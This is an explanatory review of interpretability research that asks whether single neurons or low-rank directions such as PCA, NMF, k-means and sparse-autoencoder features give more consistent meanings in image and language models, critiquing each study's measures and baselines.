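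None of these experiments included single channels. People might have done as well or better with the top crops for the network's most active channels, so the results show that NMF directions can be consistent, but not that they are more consistent than neurons. Fel and colleagues later called NMF a promising middle ground between PCA and k-means, but they compared extraction methods only with one another, not with single channels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that NMF needs enough images of a class to find useful concepts. It also says that methods are hard to compare because there is no agreed measure of how well people understand a concept.

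*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) compared directions with neurons in an image model. It took the images that most activated a neuron, grouped them by their activation vectors, and derived a "concept vector" from each group. The images' activation vectors had much higher cosine similarity with the concept vectors than with the neuron's own direction.

A test based on cosine similarity is almost guaranteed to favour averaged directions over single neurons, whatever the directions mean. If an activation vector has 100 equal entries, its cosine similarity with any one neuron is only 0.1, because the neuron accounts for one of those entries. Its similarity with the average of several nearly identical vectors is close to 1. The average would score higher even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning.

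### K-means against 256 channels

Klindt and colleagues used the same measure to compare single units with PCA, ICA, NMF and k-means directions from the same layer. The network was a version of ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They took activations from the end of its first main stage, which has 256 channels, and averaged them over each image. At this point, ResNet50 has just added the output of the preceding few convolutions to a running total and applied ReLU, so these channels are more like residual stream coordinates with a ReLU than like the hidden units of an MLP layer.

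K-means directions scored higher than single channels on the researchers' Interpretability Index, which is the average similarity of the top five images. This held for every layer of the LPIPS network they used to compute similarity. The k-means directions also scored higher than the PCA, ICA and NMF directions. Their average score was −0.0159, and the best average for a sparse autoencoder was −0.0188. The scores are presumably negative because LPIPS measures distance, in which case the top images of a k-means direction were about 15% closer together than those of an autoencoder feature.

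The study shows the scores of the other three methods only in a chart, and its only comment on them is that k-means did better. So it supports a claim about k-means, not about low-rank directions in general. Even the k-means directions were hardly low-rank. The smallest set had half as many directions as there were channels, so the study doesn't show how well ten or twenty directions would do.

Klindt and colleagues also ran the two-choice task, using the similarity measure to choose between the two images. They made the task harder by using images from further down the activation range instead of only the extremes. K-means directions were more predictable than channels at every level of difficulty, so their advantage is not limited to the top five images. The advantage was largest with average colour as the similarity measure, smaller with LPIPS, and smallest with the category label. Much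 of what k-means found in this early layer may therefore be groups of images with similar colours, which are consistent but not very informative.

The most serious problem is that the advantage of k-means directions over channels also appeared in an untrained network, so it can't all be due to concepts the network learned. Training did change what the directions responded to. Colour predicted the activations best before training, and category labels became more useful after it.

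A simple explanation is that k-means groups images whose activation vectors are similar, and similar images have similar activation vectors in almost any network. The images that score highest on a cluster's average therefore tend to look alike. In effect, k-means selects directions for something very close to what the Interpretability Index measures, whereas PCA selects them for variance. One could check how much this matters by running k-means on the raw pixels, or on the colours alone, and scoring the resulting groups in the same way. If they do about as well, the high scores provide little information about the network.

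Another experiment split the channels into the 128 with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, and ran k-means on each half separately. The directions from the two halves scored about the same, and both sets scored higher than the channels they came from. So the low-scoring channels were about as useful for grouping images as the high-scoring ones, although the top images for each low-scoring channel had less in common. This would be expected if those channels carry information jointly, as the superposition hypothesis holds, but also if each half preserves which images look alike.

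The researchers also added pairs of channels together and compared each sum's score with that of the better channel:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a, b) = \mathrm{II}(a + b) - \max\big(\mathrm{II}(a),\, \mathrm{II}(b)\big)$$

Synergy was negative for most pairs, meaning that adding a second channel usually made the top images less consistent. A good fraction of pairs did improve, and the paper illustrates the two best. However, 256 channels form 32,640 pairs, so a few would show large gains by chance. The channels with the highest scores had the least to gain from being paired. A channel that already responds to one kind of image is evidently better used on its own, which is a reason not to replace every neuron with a mixture.

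One result supports the idea that the nonlinearity makes neurons meaningful. Channels that tended to be active on their own scored higher for interpretability than those whose activity tracked the average activity of the others. The researchers suggest that a neuron has to be interpretable by itself if it is the only one active for a group of inputs.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar debate in neuroscience over whether single cells respond to specific things, such as one's grandmother, or information is spread across many cells. Klindt and colleagues applied their method to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, including 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, and to brain scans of eight people. K-means directions were again more predictable than single units, which the researchers take as support for superposition in the brain as well. But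 similar images produce similar activity in an untrained network, a trained one and a monkey's visual cortex, and that may be enough to give k-means its advantage in all three.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

These results all come from convolutional networks, and some may not hold for transformer MLP layers. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while an MLP layer in a current model has thousands of neurons. Neurons could compare less well with other directions than they did in AlexNet if superposition is stronger, or better if it is weaker. Plain NMF also doesn't suit gated activations. Klindt and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions in an image, which mixes its responses to everything in the image, whereas a transformer's MLP neuron has a separate activation for each patch.

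Bau and colleagues' rotation test is the easiest to repeat on a transformer, since it needs only the activations and a labelled set of images. One could rotate the activation vectors of an MLP layer and count how many concepts the new axes detect. Elhage, Hume and colleagues' argument about privileged bases predicts that rotation would lower this count for MLP activations, but lower it little or not at all for the residual stream.

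The main evidence from vision transformers is about the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach and colleagues, studied CLIP ViT-L, which has 24 layers. CLIP adds a token to each image to collect information about the whole image. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on this token's residual stream vector after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and on the model's final output.

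The original coordinates of these vectors averaged 0.0135 on the MonoSemanticity score at all five places. With as many features as coordinates, a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, the type that scored best overall, averaged 0.05 in layer 11 and 0.17 in layer 22. With four times as many features, it averaged 0.05 and 0.23. At the final output, about 90% of the features in the equal-sized version scored higher than the coordinates. So the features don't need to outnumber the coordinates to score better, although the score probably disadvantages the coordinates because they are active on almost every image.

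The autoencoder's features were more consistent when it could use only one per image on average, but it was less accurate. It reproduced 31% of the variance, compared with 75% when it could use 50 features per image.

Pach and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing a short list. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns its features in nested groups. The first few have to reconstruct the vectors as well as they can on their own, then the first few dozen have to do so, and so on. The leading features are therefore under much the same pressure as a low-rank list, which has to cover all the data with few directions. The researchers trained one on CLIP's vectors for photographs of plants and animals, with these results:

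| Features, in order | Average MonoSemanticity score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4–16 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 17–69 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 70–359 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 360–1,536 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The highest scores rise in the later groups partly because those groups contain more features, but the averages, which aren't inflated by group size, rise too. The later features also tended to respond to more closely related species. The leading features thus seem to be the broadest, as one would expect when three directions represent every plant and animal.

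This seems to contradict the result for Pythia's MLP layer, where the first 30 or so PCA directions were the easiest to explain. But the two measures differ in how they score broad meanings. A direction that responds to all birds has a simple explanation, so it can get a good automated interpretability score. Its top images may show a penguin, a parrot and an owl, which may score lower on embedding similarity than three photographs of parrots. The leading directions may therefore seem more or less consistent depending on whether one accepts "birds" as a single meaning.

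The autoencoder features also affected what a larger model wrote. When the researchers fixed one feature at a high value in the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, its one-word descriptions became more similar to the feature's top images. With a blank white image as input, the similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.19 for a random class name and image and 0.28 for a correctly matched pair. This is evidence that the features have a causal role, but it doesn't show that their role is greater than that of neurons.

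### Factorising a model that captions images

Parekh and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and SNMF to a multimodal transformer. Their main model passes an image through CLIP and then OPT-6.7B, a language model that writes the caption. For each of several common words, such as "dog", they collected images whose captions contained it. They factorised OPT's residual stream vectors at that word, near the end of the model, into 20 directions. They chose 20 because it was roughly the smallest number that halved SNMF's reconstruction error.

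They described each direction by its top images and the vocabulary words it promotes most. To test the descriptions, they found the direction most present in each new image and used CLIP to measure how well its words matched the image. They also measured what share of a direction's words appeared in other directions' lists. The table gives averages over 30 words. The "Largest vectors" baseline uses the longest of the original vectors as directions, without any factorisation.

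| Source of the words | Match with new images | Overlap between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | |
| PCA | 0.547 | 0.050 |
| Largest vectors | 0.626 | 0.443 |
| SNMF | 0.631 | 0.156 |
| K-means | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Human captions | 0.763 | |

The researchers prefer SNMF because it did well on both measures. But its words matched the images only barely better than words from the largest vectors did, so a good match doesn't require factorisation. SNMF's advantage over that baseline is that its directions are more distinct from one another.

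PCA's poor match may be largely due to how the test works. All the images for "dog" show dogs, so a k-means average or an original vector will promote the word "dog", which fits every test image. PCA subtracts the average first, so its directions represent differences between dogs, such as black or brown fur. This would also explain why PCA's word lists hardly overlap, while those from k-means share almost half their words.

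The test also ignores the sign of the amounts. If the positive end of a PCA direction means "black" and the negative end means "brown", an image of a brown dog has a large negative amount, and the test would assign it the words for black. SNMF can't have this problem because its amounts are never negative. Describing the two ends of each PCA direction separately would make the comparison fairer.

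Parekh and colleagues tested consistency directly only in a small study of four hand-picked SNMF directions for "dog". They labelled 160 test images by hand and, for each direction, counted how many of the images with at least half its maximum amount showed the expected concept. This was 100% for hot dogs, 93% for black dogs, 76% for brown or orange dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog direction also responded to toy dogs, and the brown dog direction sometimes responded to dark ones. The researchers suggest that prominent concepts have their own directions while rarer ones share them. A low-rank method should behave this way when there are more features than directions, which seems to be the case here even though every image had a caption containing the same word.

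## Can one direction change meaning from one input to another?

The comparisons so far assume that a direction means the same thing wherever it is active. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Doubling one layer's activations in a purely linear network would only double everything downstream, but in a real network it can also switch later neurons on or off, which changes the directions in later layers. When Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for an image of a cougar, the convolutional network InceptionV1 classified the animal as a cheetah. They proposed that the basic unit of meaning might be a region of activation space instead of a direction.

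### Regions in a two-neuron layer

Take a layer with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; x_1), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 3), \qquad y = a_1 - 2a_2$$

Neuron 1 is on where $x_1$ is above 0, and neuron 2 is on where $x_1 + x_2$ is above 3. These two boundaries cut the plane of possible inputs into four regions, and the layer follows a different formula in each:

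| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | $0$ |
| on | off | $x_1$ |
| off | on | $-2x_1 - 2x_2 + 6$ |
| on | on | $-x_1 - 2x_2 + 6$ |

The inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, but their outputs are 1, 0 and −3. A short vector in this direction raises the output and a long one lowers it, because the long one lies in another region.

Black and colleagues call these regions polytopes and identify each one by which neurons are on. Two neighbouring regions differ in a single neuron, so their formulas are usually similar. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature might correspond to a group of neighbouring regions. Smooth nonlinearities such as GELU blur the boundaries, but the argument is much the same.

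A single region is too small to be a useful unit. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a tiny two-layer transformer to match brackets, with 256 ReLU neurons in each MLP layer. Across 220,738 sampled inputs, the first MLP layer produced 67,313 different on/off patterns and the second produced 145,834. The second layer therefore averaged about 1.5 inputs per region, too few to work out what a region means.

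Trained language models seem to have much larger regions in which their output barely changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran models on pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". They then gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's vector to the other's. The output hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. During a typical move in Qwen2-0.5B, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, the output didn't jump. It didn't jump in models with random weights either, so training must create these larger regions. But the experiment doesn't show what any one direction means inside them.

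### What the 2022 experiments found

Black and colleagues first checked whether nearby activation vectors share a meaning. For GPT-2 Small, they took six tokens from each 1,024-token text and grouped the tokens by their full vector of 3,072 MLP values. Most groups had a single theme, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Grouping by on/off patterns alone also put related tokens together, such as "http" and "https".

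This is weak evidence for regions over directions. It shows only that similar inputs have similar activation vectors, which one would expect anyway, as a commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out. It would be much more surprising if the scores on one polysemantic direction fell into several ranges, each with its own clear meaning. The paper doesn't report such a test.

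Black and colleagues tested low-rank directions, using NMF to find 64 of them in the activations of GPT-2 Small's fourth MLP layer. They computed the cosine similarity between each direction and every sampled activation vector, then checked which groups the most similar vectors belonged to. They judged the directions "largely monosemantic", while single neurons still looked highly polysemantic. If meaning depended strongly on regions, even these directions should have mixed several meanings. The researchers found similar NMF directions in InceptionV1.

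The paper was meant to challenge directions, but it contains some of the few results that favour low-rank directions over neurons in a transformer's MLP layer. However, it illustrates them with only a few charts and gives no scores for either the directions or the neurons. The test also relies on cosine similarity, which tends to favour directions that combine many neurons. Most importantly, cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vector, so the test couldn't have detected a direction whose meaning changes with strength.

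The evidence on activation strength comes from an experiment on InceptionV1. Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where a scaled activation vector crossed many boundaries. They found the most boundaries about halfway between the original vector and zero. As they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class kept changing. So at best, the boundaries show how weak an activation can get before its meaning changes, but they don't show how strong it can get.

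The evidence better supported another prediction, that there would be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The researchers found slightly more per unit of distance, and the difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Boundaries are therefore related to what the network has learned, but a small average difference doesn't show that regions are a better unit than directions.

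### Does normalisation solve the problem?

Transformers differ from InceptionV1 in a way that matters here. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before every MLP layer, by subtracting the average of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}$$

Layer normalization turns both (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The model also applies a learned rescaling and shift, which one can treat as part of the next matrix. Since the MLP layer receives the same input in both cases, scaling up the residual stream can't move that input into a different region.

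*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a forum post, concludes from this that each direction in the residual stream has one meaning for any given MLP layer. But it defines "monosemantic" as having the same linear formula at every length. A GPT-2 with random weights meets that definition perfectly, so the definition doesn't test whether the inputs that score highly on a direction share a meaning.

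The argument also covers only a vector that consists of one direction and nothing else. In the comments, the post's author agreed that other directions present at the same time can still push the normalised vector into another region. The two-neuron layer shows how, even without the constant −3, so that $a_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$. Both boundaries now pass through zero, and scaling an input never changes its region. Compare what happens when we add the vector (1, 0) to two different inputs:

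| Input | Output before | Output after adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| (4, −3) | 2 | 1 |

The same addition raises one output and lowers the other, because neuron 2 is off for the first input and on for the second. Rescaling every input to length 1 doesn't change this. The first output then rises from 0.32 to 0.55, and the second falls from 0.40 to 0.17.

McCann's transformer also normalises its inputs and has no constants in its MLP layers, yet it had tens of thousands of regions. Normalisation removes one way for a direction's effect to change, but that effect can still depend on what else is present. Sharkey accepted in a forum reply that normalisation may push networks towards meaningful directions, but pointed out that each layer is still nonlinear.

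Normalisation also has little bearing on directions in the MLP activations, because it is applied before the neurons. In the layer without the constant, the inputs (1, −3), (4, −3) and (1, 1), all rescaled to length 1, produce activation vectors with lengths of 0.32, 0.82 and 1.58. An input's score on a PCA or NMF direction can therefore still be large or small.

The size of the score can also matter in later layers. An amount $c$ of a direction $v$ adds $c\,W_{\text{out}}v$ to the residual stream, and the next layer normalises the total. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and $W_{\text{out}}v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. An amount of 1 turns the residual stream by about 6 degrees, while an amount of 10 turns it by 45 degrees, which is much more likely to move the next layer's input into a different region.

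### Do different strengths have different meanings?

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that one unit can represent different concepts at different activation levels. Their units are entries of the hidden state vectors that layers produce, which may not be MLP neurons. Among news articles in four categories, those about science and technology activated unit 1525 of a Llama model over a range of levels. Articles near the middle of that range were typical of the category, while those near the top also touched on business and those near the bottom on world news or sport.

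They tested this by suppressing a concept only when a unit's activation fell within that concept's range. Compared with suppressing the whole unit, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or 14 in Llama.

These results don't necessarily mean that the model assigns separate meanings to separate ranges. If articles in different categories have different average activation vectors, their average scores will differ along almost any direction, including a random one. Suppressing a narrower range also changes fewer inputs, so it should do less damage. Repeating both tests on random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the units.

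*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* describes a manual inspection of 128 channels in image models, of which about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations found 31%. Even channels that detect a single concept are less specific at weak activations, so the 85% figure probably overstates how many channels have several distinct meanings.

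### Many small low-rank regions

If directions mean different things in different places, one could fit a separate short list of directions to each part of activation space. Shafran and colleagues did this in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), using a method called a mixture of factor analysers. They applied it to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, not to MLP activations. The method describes a vector $x$ in region $k$ as

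$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the ten columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ holds the amounts of those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. To decide which region a vector belongs to, the method computes the probability of each:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of all vectors that region $k$ accounts for, and $p_k(x)$ is how likely the region is to produce $x$. Training starts from k-means clusters and adjusts the centres, directions and noise together to make the observed vectors as likely as possible.

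Shafran and colleagues fitted versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers of each model. Each region is low-rank, with ten directions and a centre, but together the regions have far more directions than the 4,096 entries in Llama's residual stream. Counting the centres, 1,000 regions have 11,000 directions and 32,000 regions have 352,000. A region's ten directions can be rotated among themselves without changing the fit, as in PCA, so the researchers treat the space those directions span, not each direction, as the unit of meaning.

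They classified regions as narrow or broad by having GPT-5-mini read 25 likely contexts for each. A narrow region in Llama covered the word "National" in different contexts. One of its local directions promoted words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress". A broad region covered genres of fiction, with local directions for fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. Gemma's regions were mostly narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Related regions tended to be close together. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

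These examples are easy to interpret, but the study has no baseline from an untrained network, where vectors for the same word would also cluster. The examples also don't show that a local direction changes meaning outside its region. Shafran and colleagues note that adding a local direction often promotes a recognisable theme even when the starting vector is outside that region.

They also estimated what share of each vector's description people could interpret, weighting each part by its size. The share was 96% for the mixture and 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures are hard to compare because the mixture describes a vector with two parts, a centre and a local adjustment, while an autoencoder uses many features. The raters also judged each adjustment as a whole, by comparing the vector's nearest neighbours with distant members of the same region.

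The centres worked well for steering. The test was similar to the one for SNMF, except that the researchers moved the residual stream partway towards a centre instead of adding a direction to it. The centres' median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, apart from one layer where the mixture did worse. Telling the model what to write about worked better than either method.

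In a follow-up test, the researchers added a centre to the residual stream, as one would an ordinary direction, and the average score in one Gemma layer fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Autoencoder features added the same way scored about 0.20. This suggests that a centre works better as a place to move towards than as a direction to push in, though the strengths they tried may have suited the autoencoder features better.

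The localisation tests measured whether swapping selected parts of a model's activations changes one fact without disturbing others. Three tasks concerned a place's continent, language or country, and the fourth concerned the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows percent accuracy. DAS, in the last column, learns its directions from labelled examples.

| Model | Task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
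|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

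The mixture beat the autoencoders on every task and PCA on all but one. It had an advantage over the autoencoders because the researchers fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's training examples and reported the best of several settings, while the autoencoders were trained on general text.

To test whether dividing the data into regions helped, Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analysis to all the data, with as many directions as the mixture has in one region. On the three tasks about places, this small global set of directions did as well as the mixture. On answer position, it scored only about 35% in both models. They take this as evidence that harder tasks need local directions.

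But the single model probably failed because it had too few directions, not because they were global. It had only 25 or 50 for that task, while the mixtures had between 2,600 and 12,750, counting their centres. PCA also uses one global set of directions, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3% on the same task, beating the mixture in Llama.

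## Have neurons been judged by the wrong standard?

Most of the low scores that neurons got before 2025 came from one kind of test, in which a person or a language model tried to describe the inputs that activate a neuron. In 2026, several researchers argued that this test had made neurons look less interpretable than they are. They instead examined how few neurons a task needs, what neurons add to the residual stream, and whether a description of a neuron predicts its activations on new text. Apart from some experiments on image models, this work studied neurons in the MLP activations of transformers, mostly in gated layers. It mainly compared them with sparse autoencoders and with earlier scores for neurons, so results that favor neurons don't necessarily count against PCA or NMF directions.

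### How few neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to make verbs agree with their subjects. This contradicts a common belief that describing a model takes far more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. They attribute the earlier results behind that belief to the choice of units and the method for ranking them.

Their test uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each opening, $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Take a candidate set of units $C$, and fix every other unit at its average value. The set's faithfulness is

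$$\frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_{\text{full}} - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $m_\varnothing$ from a model with all the units fixed. If these are 4 and 0, and the candidate set gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing the units in $C$ and leaving the rest alone, which should bring the same fraction close to zero. This catches a set that works but has a duplicate elsewhere in the model. For each of four sentence types, they chose the units on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

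Earlier studies treated the entries of the MLP output as neurons. But each actual neuron writes to all 4,096 entries. If one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, a set of neurons only has to include that one, but it would take most of the 4,096 output entries to pass on the same vector. This is probably why switching to MLP activations made the sets about a hundred times smaller.

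The rest of the gap came from how the neurons were ranked. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, but is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats part of each nonlinearity as a constant. Swish, for instance, is $t$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and the copy holds that factor at its current value.

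This helps, for example, at $t = -1.28$, where Swish reaches its lowest point, about −0.28, and its gradient is zero. A method that multiplies the input by the ordinary gradient gives it no credit. With the factor held at 0.22, the gradient is 0.22, and multiplying it by $t$ gives the correct −0.28. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as gated neurons do, because crediting each factor with the whole product would count the product twice. The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons and measured faithfulness on the original model.

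The same neuron at two token positions counts as two of the 200 units. The sentences also follow rigid templates. Arora and colleagues traced a less mechanical task too, where Llama must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons mapped the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

These results show that a few neurons can carry a behaviour, but not that each of those neurons has one meaning or that neurons are better than other directions. If the activations of 200 neurons all rise together when the subject is plural, one direction that weights all 200 carries the same information and would count as a set of size one by this measure. A method that learns from labelled pairs could find such a direction, but PCA on a broad sample of text probably wouldn't, because grammatical number accounts for so little of the variance.

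### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is 4e:55, a channel of the convolutional network InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it famous, but argues in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers misread the neuron. Once Cammarata looked for what a pointed cat's face and a car front have in common, it seemed obvious that both have a V shape.

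The channel responds to other V shapes too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* mentions flames and fox faces, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Rounded shapes suppress the channel. The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars", which predicts none of this. A stronger test would be to choose a set of pointed and rounded objects in advance and then measure the channel's response to them.

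Cammarata found more than a hundred channels in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different objects. Consistency tests based on object categories would underrate all of them.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, a circuit from the same 2020 paper. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

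In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, without changing the size or the data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The networks stayed easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the increase in unrelated mixtures we would expect from superposition. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't have to produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in this family of image models.

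### Audits of language models

For language models, the essay relies on audits of sampled neurons. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had one main function, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could differ. Separating the poles makes sense in a gated layer, but a fair comparison would also have to separate the two poles of each PCA direction.

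The essay contrasts the 90% with a figure from 2023, when the project behind Bills and colleagues' scores found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that this is not a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata's new audit of GPT-2 XL itself is a closer comparison. It found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the increase. Since the model is the same, the increase comes entirely from better tools and a different idea of what counts as interpretable, and the audit doesn't separate their effects.

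Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron's inputs could easily call them unrelated.

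Some mixtures of inputs look arbitrary only because the observer can't read them. A neuron in a frontier language model activated mostly on "pr", but also on strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. The strings were in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. After Cammarata decoded them and translated the Bengali, these inputs fit the "pr" pattern too.

If a neuron acquired its meanings through recursive generalization, a chain of intermediate steps during training should connect them. Superposition should leave no such chain, because the meanings it combines have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Watching neurons develop is therefore better evidence than looking for a theme in the inputs that activate them after training, because a determined observer can usually find one.

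### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. He said several of its examples still look polysemantic to him and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why this objection is strong. If a chain of small steps were enough to make one meaning, the chain could continue from "do it yourself" to home repairs, then to hardware shops, then to retail. Each step is reasonable, but "iy" and retail don't share a meaning in any useful sense. Knowing how a neuron came to respond to both would explain the mixture, but the neuron still wouldn't have a single meaning.

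Cammarata already accepts part of this in the essay, writing that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. Related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two, for example, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards the exact score as less important than why things share a neuron, and included a rough number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

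According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. The two descriptions are compatible, and whether they count as one meaning or two depends on how we define a meaning.

But the definition matters a lot when comparing neurons with low-rank directions. A lenient standard raises the score of anything rated by it, and people found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions in BERT. An audit of neurons alone can't show how much of the 90% is due to leniency. If the same auditor rated neurons, PCA directions and random directions without knowing which was which, any difference between them would be informative even under a loose definition.

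Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts researchers can guarantee that they fully understand what a neuron does. A neuron with an obvious main function could have another that matters only in combination with other neurons. The same doubt applies to a PCA direction, arguably more so, since each direction combines the activity of thousands of neurons.

### Roles and predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, studied what neurons do rather than what they mean. It examined the experts' neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation on a given input and which later ones used its output. It then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each representing one computational role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for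 an overwhelming share of their effect on the model. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of a neuron's inputs as secondary. A neuron could have one role, such as predicting a closing bracket, while its top inputs come from code, mathematics and novels. It would have one mode but score poorly on semantic consistency if the judge looked at topics. Weighting modes by their effect also means that a neuron with a rare second meaning counts as having one main role. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

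The study includes random-direction baselines, which help test whether the neuron basis is special. One can count the modes of a mixture of neurons in the same way, by tracing what drives its score and what uses it. But a comparison with random mixtures can't show whether PCA or NMF directions have fewer modes than neurons, because PCA and NMF choose directions based on patterns in the data.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

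- **Detection.** A language model that judged passages from the description was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron undid 73% of the damage that removing it had caused, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
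- **Writing inputs.** A language model used the description to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest of these. A description such as "American geography" would often be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random text. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random features reached 88% on a detection test, so a high score doesn't require a particularly good direction. Simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the strength of each activation and checks the effect on the model. The written inputs are also hard to dismiss, since inputs based on a vague description would be unlikely to activate the neuron more strongly than every passage in such a large sample. But they show only that the description captures one way to activate the neuron strongly, and there may be others.

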